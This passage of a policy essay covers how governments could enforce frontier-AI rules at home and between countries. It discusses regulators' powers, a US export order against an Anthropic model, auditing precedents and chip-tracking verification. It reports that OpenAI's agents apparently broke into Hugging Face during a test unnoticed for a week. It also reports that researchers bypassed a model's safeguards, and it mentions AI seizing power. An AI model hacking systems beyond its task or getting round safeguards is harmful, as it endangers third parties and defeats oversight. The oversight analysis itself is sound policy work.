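The Sanders–Casar ban might also apply, if a court decided that hacking on this scale was enough to disempower humanity.

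Three of the entries depend on what "imminent", "immediate" or "near-term" means. The developer's lawyers would say that no one is preparing an attack. The government's lawyers could reply that the release is only 30 days away and that criminals could start using the model within hours. A judge could accept either argument. Legislators could settle this by specifying that a planned release counts as an imminent risk when the model has crossed a named threshold.

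If the first reading stands, officials will have to see an attack coming, and the Hugging Face breach suggests how hard that can be. OpenAI's agents broke in between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, so a power that depended on evidence of an imminent attack would have been no use.

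Stopping the release would also do harm here, because banks, hospitals and software companies could not use the model to defend themselves. The regulator could avoid much of that harm by refusing a general release but approving a limited one, for example to the 50 security firms in the earlier safety case. OpenAI did something similar when it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities. OpenAI chose that group itself, but a licensing authority could make the choice and revise it later.

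Blocking the release would not stop the developer's staff from using the model. If the MONITOR Act's licence applies only to release, the regulator could refuse approval for a year while the company used the model every day to build a better one. Amodei's wait would prevent such use for 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency extended it. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test a model before its developer used it internally, but in this example the staff began using the model before anyone outside the company had seen the results.

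## Enforcing the rules within a country

To make the staff in the last example stop using their model, a regulator needs the legal power to order them to stop and to punish a refusal. It also needs access to the developer's computers and records to check whether the staff have obeyed. It needs employees who can understand those records, and enough money to compete with AI companies to hire them. It has to act within days, because the staff can already use the model to build its successor.

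Governments often divide these resources between different bodies. An article in War on the Rocks, an online journal on defence and security, argues that Congress has to set up a body to evaluate models and give officials the legal power to act on its results. If officials lack that power, the government falls back on poorly suited emergency powers. It may also issue orders that no confirmed finding supports if it has no credible evaluator.

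### What the existing bodies can do

| Body | How it gets access | Can it stop a model? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | The developer agrees | No | None |
| UK AISI | The developer agrees | No | None |
| EU AI Office | It can demand access | Yes, within the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | The developer files reports | No express power | $1 million per violation |
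| New York, from January 2027 | The developer files reports | No express power | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

CAISI is a small part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which urges Congress to fund NIST's AI work fully, puts CAISI's last appropriation at $10 million, out of $1.85 billion for NIST. NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) lists CAISI's current funding as $11 million and its planned funding for the 2027 fiscal year as $28 million. If one examiner costs $400,000 a year, including computing and overheads, $11 million would pay for about 27 examiners and $28 million for 70. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from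 more resources", FedScoop reported.

The Commerce Department has far more money for enforcement than for evaluation. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, wants to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, according to S&P Global (2026). Most of that budget would go to policing exports other than AI models, but the total would still be more than ten times what CAISI would get.

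UK AISI is better staffed. It has reported funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and its cyber ranges are among the most demanding public tests of a model's hacking ability. But it has no power to compel anyone either, so a company could refuse to hand over a model without breaking the law.

The EU AI Office has the broadest legal powers of these bodies. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model through the developer's interface or source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can also order a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and fine a developer that refuses. A company can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

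The maximum fine would hurt a large company much more than a small laboratory. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion would risk €1.5 billion, while a laboratory funded by investors and with no sales would risk €15 million. That is a small part of the cost of training a frontier model, so the laboratory might treat the fine as a business expense.

The EU's procedure is also slow compared with an emergency order. The Office may open a structured dialogue before it requires anything, and the developer can offer commitments during it. The Office sent its first binding requests for information 27 days after its powers took effect. In 2025 the Commission put the Office's staff at more than 125, many of whom work on other parts of AI policy and do not test models. Another 38 were added in summer 2026.

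### State laws

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also summarize for the office any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, which partly closes the gap left by rules that begin when a model is released.

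*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind California's law. Developers know most about their models, so the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The report predicts that the law will produce evidence for later, stricter policies, and says California still has to strengthen the organisations that do the checking.

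Finding people for that work is hard. Of the report's writers and advisers, one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI.

New York will give developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and its Department of Financial Services will house a new office to oversee them. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. In California and New York the attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report or makes false statements, but the penalties are small. California's heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, so a $1 million fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of their revenue. For larger companies, bad publicity and lawsuits from customers probably matter more than the fine.

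### The order against Claude Fable 5

The US government found a stronger tool in export-control law. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer networks.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The US government then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around the safeguards.

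At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model without a licence, wherever they lived. It gave no specific details of the danger. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

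*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. He described the result of the bypass as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things without any bypass.

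On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick twelve questions. They asked what evidence the department had, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, what would have to happen for access to return, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A regulator with a settled procedure would have published the answers to most of these questions before issuing any order.

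A Commerce Department letter of 26 June let Anthropic resume supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, after Lutnick decided that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department withdrew the order altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that watches requests and blocks dangerous ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique Amazon found, but also blocks harmless programming work more often. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of getting through, somebody who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic adds that the information in the remaining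 cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and that it also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic benefits from that verdict, so its account deserves some caution. The account is also hard to reconcile with the order. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, and when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. If Anthropic's account is right, somebody else in the government may have judged the danger differently, or CAISI may have reached its view only after the order. Outsiders can't tell what happened without CAISI's own report.

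The government took a model away from hundreds of millions of people three days after its release, while the bills in Congress allow 18 months for some duties to begin. The government already had access before the launch, when it worked with Anthropic on testing the safeguards, but it had no agreed rule for how serious a weakness has to be before a model must be withdrawn.

Anthropic is now drafting such a rule with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score each way around a safeguard on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort an attack would take and how easily others could find the method. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's account of it is right. A regulator could attach consequences to these scores, but it would have to check the definitions because the companies writing them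 would be subject to the rule.

The order was also poorly suited to the larger dangers. It concerned foreigners and did not forbid Anthropic's American staff to use the models or train better ones. It would not have stopped the developer in the last example from having American employees build a successor, or an American executive from using an AI to take power at home.

### Whether using a model is an export

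Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs an export licence. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has regularly sent these letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters named particular customers. Just Security calls the breadth of the order against Anthropic unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

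The cited regulation fits this use poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation concerns military-intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, and that the letter did not identify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The main legal dispute is whether someone who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export. Under the rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But this requires a *release* of the technology, and a Fable 5 user never sees the model's parameters or source code. The government has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It also does not count giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer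 can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, so access to the model gives away the technology itself. Anthropic has made similar complaints about Chinese developers. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, adds in the government's favor that the rules define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and that a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify. He finds the legal authority plausible, but he also points out that in January the House thought it necessary to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access.

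If the government is right, it can cut off foreign access to almost any American model by sending a letter. Its critics argue that the order could validly cover only people who handle the model's parameters, such as some of Anthropic's foreign engineers, who may be the same people the company needs to repair a fault. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and the government withdrew it a week later, so it may avoid a court ruling.

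### Appealing to the department that issued the order

A company that receives such an order has few ways to contest it. Under the export rules in BIS's *Part 756*, it has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary who heads BIS. He must decide within "a reasonable time", and his decision is final. The order stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it. In this case the Under Secretary was Kessler, who defended the order before Congress, and the letter came from his superior, Lutnick.

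Companies normally challenge federal agencies in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, but US Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* exempts export-control decisions from that act's sections on rule-making and judicial review. Anthropic could still have argued that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those claims are generally harder to prove. If the government relied on classified evidence, its lawyers could have shown it to the judge without showing it to Anthropic.

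All this would have taken longer than the 18 days the models were offline, so Anthropic had a strong reason to negotiate. It promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments are sensible, and the company says some continue earlier work. But a company will agree to a lot when its main product is offline, and a rival that received no letter doesn't have to make the same commitments.

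Kessler also said that the officials from other departments who review export licence applications did not have to approve a letter of this kind. War on the Rocks recommends replacing such improvised orders with a narrow emergency power. Officials would have to give written reasons, the restriction would have to be proportionate and expire after a set time, and a court could review it. The burden of proof would stay with the government throughout. This would slow the government very little, because it could still act first, as long as it defended its decision within days.

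### Government examiners and the FDA

Any emergency power depends on someone having tested the model competently. Congress and the states could assign the testing to government staff, licensed independent verifiers or evaluators embedded in the companies. Older industries have tried close equivalents of all three.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the best-known example of government staff doing the checking. A company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and FDA scientists review the data themselves. In 1960 one of them, Frances Kelsey, held up the application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law at the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Meanwhile, doctors abroad discovered that the drug had caused severe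 deformities in thousands of babies. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a new drug could not go on sale until the FDA approved it.

Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait has the same weakness as the old drug law, because it expires automatically unless an agency extends it. Kelsey's story suggests that a waiting period can work if the examiners are stubborn and the law lets them restart it.

The FDA's approach has also harmed patients through delay. By the 1980s its reviews commonly took more than two years, and people dying of AIDS protested outside its offices. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Review times roughly halved. But in 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed their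 data. If Carpenter's team was right, examiners under time pressure approve things they would otherwise have questioned, and a 45-day or 60-day limit on AI tests could have the same effect.

An AI agency could charge similar fees, which would spare taxpayers the cost and let it pay examiners more than CAISI can. Copying the FDA's pace would be harder. A year-long review is bearable for a drug, which stays the same after approval and may remain on sale for decades. But an AI model may be out of date in a year, and its developer may change it several times before then.

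### Licensed verifiers and Enron

Independent verifiers could grow faster than a government agency, since private firms can hire quickly and pay market salaries. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general recognise private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405, a narrower California bill from the same year by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on conflicts of interest. The agency would also collect complaints about them.

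SB 813 would have made certification voluntary, with a legal defence as a strong reason to seek it. But developers would have chosen their own verifiers, giving verifiers a reason to be lenient. The attorney general could have withdrawn recognition from a lax verifier, though perhaps only after a model it had certified did harm. The defence would also have made it harder for people hurt by that model to win compensation. AB 1405 would create no such defence, but its register of auditors would not show whether they are competent.

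Financial auditing has had this problem for a long time. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts from its investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. If Andersen had lost Enron as a client by being strict, it would have lost the consulting work as well.

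Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and requires audit firms to replace the partner in charge of a company's audit every five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors. Companies still pay their own auditors. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in 46 per cent of the audits they examined. The inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Even so, two decades of supervision have not made auditing reliable.

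Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually well above. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

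Legislators could copy this design for AI, although a model is harder to measure than a chimney. Developers would pay into a fund, an agency would assign verifiers at random, and CAISI would repeat a sample of their tests. If CAISI repeated one test in five, there would be about a 67 per cent chance that it repeated at least one of the results from a verifier that had falsified five. A staff of 70 could do this more easily than it could test every model itself. Random assignment requires several competent verifiers, however, and in 2026 there were few.

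### Embedded evaluators and Boeing

An embedded evaluator can watch a developer's ordinary work, rather than only what the developer has prepared for a verifier who visits for a few weeks. At OpenAI, an outsider with an employee's access could have seen the warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach and asked why the test was still running.

Aviation shows what can go wrong when examiners work inside a company. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets employees of manufacturers such as Boeing approve much of the work on its behalf. They know the aircraft far better than a visiting official would, and air travel became very safe during the decades in which the FAA relied on them. But the company whose work they approve also pays them and manages their careers.

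When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. During development its engineers made the software much more powerful. Key FAA officials did not learn of the change, and the FAA agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019 two of the aircraft crashed after the sensor gave false readings, killing 346 people. A House committee that investigated later cited a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, in which 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived undue pressure.

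The FAA had approved one version of the software, but the aircraft flew with another, just as Mythos Preview kept its name while its abilities changed. An embedded evaluator could catch such a change if the developer had to report it and the evaluator could inspect the new version without asking permission.

The company also shouldn't employ the evaluator. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission pays its own inspectors to work full time at nuclear power plants, and moves them after at most seven years so they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. An AI evaluator would need the same independence and a direct way to reach someone who can halt the work. An evaluator who needed the company's approval to publish, as METR did with OpenAI, would be little use in a dispute.

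Embedded evaluators would be best at noticing secret projects, unusual instructions and changes to a model, which may not appear in a test report. But they are expensive, and each one who learns a company's secrets is another person spies can recruit. Licensed verifiers are better suited to routine tests that several firms can repeat. Officials, who answer to courts and voters, should keep the power to block a model, and they need enough examiners of their own to tell when a verifier is wrong.

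### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary promises. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks:

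1. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any faults.

The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies said it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

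On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) lists its members, who include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it must deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be about 1 February 2027.

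Members of the Force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that each company would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' controls are due on 31 January, by which time the board committees should also have met. The auditors will therefore start work before the standards they need are settled. That is tolerable if they spend January learning how the companies work, but a favourable report from that month would mean little.

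Like Sarbanes-Oxley, which Congress passed after Enron, the Accord relies on independent directors to oversee the audit. It leaves out that law's inspections of auditors and its limits on what else they may sell to the client. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass after very different examinations. The auditors report to the board, whose members have a duty to shareholders and may find it hard to cancel a product worth billions of dollars.

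Still, the promises could bring outsiders into six companies within weeks, while Illinois's audits don't start until 2028. They could also create a market for auditors before a law requires audits. If a company publicly claimed to have passed an audit that never took place, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive, so even a voluntary promise has some legal weight.

The government has another voluntary scheme for unreleased models. Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), lets developers offer officials access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order states that nothing in that part authorises a compulsory licence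 for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Fable 5 under a different law.

Companies are unlikely to see the scheme as purely voluntary after that. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's procedure. DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first. Outsiders know little about what officials expect in such cases. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework for these reviews. A developer can't easily plan for secret rules, and if it refuses to follow them, it risks another export letter, whose legal basis lawyers still dispute.

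## Enforcing the rules between countries

The order against Fable 5 took effect within hours because Anthropic is an American company. The Commerce Department could not have sent the same letter to a lab in Beijing. It would also have trouble following a developer that moved its research abroad, or chips that a foreign company had bought and rented out. If an AI's seizure of power would be permanent, it matters little which country it starts in.

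How much one country can do alone depends partly on its lead. UK AISI estimated that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was only 4 to 7 months behind the leaders in cyber ability. A single wait of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposed, is shorter than that lead. But if American developers lost 60 days on every model and their rivals lost none, the lead would be gone after two to four models. The real loss might be smaller, because foreign developers learn much by copying American models and would have less to copy. Domestic rules are also worth having whatever other countries do, since American models carried out nearly all the break-ins described earlier. To restrain other countries, a government needs an agreement that each side can check.

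### The Baruch Plan

Governments had a similar problem in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. In March, a group of American officials and scientists, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, argued in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report that inspection alone would fail. A reactor built for peaceful purposes also makes plutonium, so inspectors would have to judge the intentions of every government that ran one. The report proposed that an international authority control the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Any such plant run by a national government would then be a violation, so inspectors would not need to work out what it was for.

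The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons first. He also wanted to keep the veto. The UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

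An AI agreement could fail over the same question of who moves first. The leading country would want to inspect its rival's data centres before slowing its AI development, but the rival would want the slowdown to come first.

### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, took on a smaller task. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and let the agency check their nuclear material. The checks, which the agency calls safeguards, work roughly like a bank audit:

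1. The government declares its nuclear material and describes the design of each plant.
2. Inspectors use records of deliveries, production and shipments to calculate how much material should be there, then measure what is there.
3. Seals and cameras guard the material between visits.
4. If the figures don't match, the agency investigates.

Inspectors can't measure every gram, so the agency has defined how much missing material matters. A *significant quantity* is the approximate amount from which a government might be able to make one bomb, allowing for waste in manufacturing. The agency also estimates the *conversion time*, which is how long the government would need to turn the material into finished metal parts. The table combines these figures with the detection goals in the IAEA's 2001 *Safeguards Glossary*. Those goals applied where the agency had not yet ruled out secret nuclear activity.

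| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in pure compounds | the same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | the same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

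In principle, the agency should detect a loss in about the time it takes to convert the material into bomb parts. The goal for metal allows longer, so a government could have the parts ready weeks before the agency had to notice the loss.

The 2001 glossary also sets the chance of detection that inspectors aim for when they take samples. A "high" level is 90 per cent and a "low" one is 20 per cent. The agency usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less. It assumes that governments may cheat by falsifying records, replacing real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors leave.

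### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year. They saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), these facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site, and the agency had no hard information about the rest.

In other buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists were developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, including one that separates uranium atoms with large electromagnets. The Americans had used this method in the 1940s and dropped it as inefficient, so few outsiders were looking for it. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* calls the method's discovery the biggest shock of the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War.

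Those inspections were possible only because Iraq had lost the war. Even then, the government's declaration of 27 April 1991 listed only the nuclear material it had already reported. Inspectors traced the separation equipment to military camps, where soldiers repeatedly refused to let them in. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), inspectors photographed a convoy trying to leave by a back entrance while guards held them at the front gate, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

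The agency had checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct, and as far as anyone could tell it was, but the agency had not checked whether it was complete.

South Africa and North Korea both put the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under pressure in the early 1990s. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons. It had already dismantled its seven devices in secret, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023). In North Korea, samples taken by the IAEA in 1992 indicated that the government had produced more plutonium than it admitted. The agency demanded a special inspection, but North Korea refused and went on to test a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the false declaration in time to act, but no government was able or willing to force North Korea to comply.

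### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2 to find out whether declarations were complete. Some of its measures needed no new law, such as wiping surfaces in places inspectors were already allowed to enter and testing the samples for traces of undeclared work. The agency put the measures that needed each government's consent into the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

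A government that accepts the protocol reports much more of its nuclear industry, including its uranium mines and the factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for places on a site they are already inspecting.

The protocol also lets the agency draw broader conclusions. According to figures from the early 2020s reported by Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA had concluded that *all* nuclear material in 72 countries was in peaceful use, and it was still evaluating 60 others. For 45 countries without the protocol, it could reach that conclusion only about the material they had declared.

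The IAEA's checks are lightest in the five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers. It inspects only selected facilities that their governments have volunteered, and those governments can withdraw material from its supervision, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. This is a bigger problem for a similar AI system than anything that happened in Iraq, because the United States and China have the strongest AI models, so an AI agency would mainly have to inspect the kind of country that the IAEA inspects least.

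### How fast an AI inspection would have to be

For AI, chips correspond roughly to nuclear material, and a training run to its conversion. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an Nvidia H100's top speed, 10,000 chips need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California and New York. With 100,000 chips, it takes about 29 days.

| Chips | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
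|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

Inspectors have to discover a forbidden run in time to stop it. If surprise visits happen at random, once every *T* days on average, the chance of at least one during a run of *D* days is 1 − e^(−*D*/*T*).

| Average time between visits | Chance of a visit during a 290-day run | Chance of a visit during a 29-day run |
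|---|---|---|
| 6 months, as at Tuwaitha | 80% | 15% |
| 30 days | over 99.9% | 62% |
| 7 days | over 99.9% | 98% |

Inspectors would have to come every 12 or 13 days on average to have a 90 per cent chance of arriving during the 29-day run, the level the IAEA calls "high". They would have to come twice as often to have the same chance of arriving before the run was half finished. Both estimates assume that inspectors can tell what the chips are doing when they arrive.

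The task would get harder every year. The IAEA's significant quantities were the same in 2022 as in 2001, because the amount of plutonium in a bomb does not depend on software, but AI algorithms keep improving. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 2.8-fold a year, the 100,000 chips could produce an equally able model in about 10 days a year later and in less than 4 days a year after that. Monthly visits would then be nearly useless, and inspectors would need to monitor the chips continuously. They would also have less chance to repair a mistake than nuclear inspectors do, because a finished model is a file that somebody can copy, while stolen plutonium is heavy and radioactive.

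### Tracking the chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) matches the main proposals for checking AI hardware to what the IAEA already does. A chip registry corresponds to nuclear accounting, monitoring electricity use corresponds to environmental sampling, and controlling the chip supply corresponds to limiting enrichment.

A registry would record every advanced chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory onwards. This is practical because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the chips that Nvidia and AMD design. But like Iraq's declaration, the registry could be correct and still incomplete, because it would miss chips that customers bought before it opened and, unless Beijing took part, chips that China makes for itself.

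A location check could show whether a registered chip is where its owner claims. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key in its hardware, and the server times the round trip. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds must come from less than 500 kilometres away. A reply from southern China, about 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 20 milliseconds. The method fails if someone extracts the key and lets another computer answer. It also doesn't show who is using the chip, since a customer in China can rent a chip in Singapore.

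Inspectors can start with simpler methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses video inspections, some of them live tours of the data centre directed by an auditor. It also discusses a newer idea called random return requests, in which the authority names a few chips at short notice and the customer has to send them back. If a customer has secretly shipped away 10 per cent of its chips, 22 random requests would give a 90 per cent chance of naming at least one of them. If only 1 per cent are missing, the same chance takes about 230 requests. A cheating government might borrow plutonium to hide a shortfall, but the customer could not easily borrow a replacement chip because the serial number would be wrong. The paper notes that such methods detect violations but do not enforce anything by themselves. It also suggests that export controls would be a good place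 to try out checks that a later treaty might need.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Large data centres are hard to hide. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, then 100,000 chips draw about 140 megawatts. A site that size would show up in satellite images, and electricity companies would notice its demand. A government could hide 10,000 chips in an ordinary industrial building far more easily, but the same training run would then take 290 days instead of 29, giving inspectors and whistleblowers more time to find it.

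Even when inspectors know of a data centre, they, like cloud providers, can't easily tell training from ordinary use. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed one solution in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would regularly save a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters. The developer would hand over a record of the training, and inspectors would repeat small, randomly chosen pieces of it to see whether the fingerprints matched.

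*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which chips produce their own logs, an international body periodically reviews the logs, and auditors investigate when someone disputes the result. Such local checks might let a company prove it obeyed a limit without revealing its secrets to a foreign inspector.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combines tamper-proof cameras, monitoring mechanisms in the chips and on-site inspectors. Where these are not enough, operators would have to turn the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. The draft answers the complaint that this is too intrusive by noting that the IAEA already collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and that American meat plants may not slaughter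 animals without a government inspector present.

Engineers have tested parts of these systems, but nobody has publicly shown that a complete system can withstand months of tampering by a government that keeps the chips in its own buildings. A developer might also spread one training run over many small sites, or disguise it as ordinary customer use. Turning chips off avoids most of these problems, but governments and companies would resist this option most.

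### The Megaspeed case

The United States already tries to control where advanced chips go, and the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, gives some idea of how well this works. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba. American investigators suspect that restricted chips also went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but has not charged the company.

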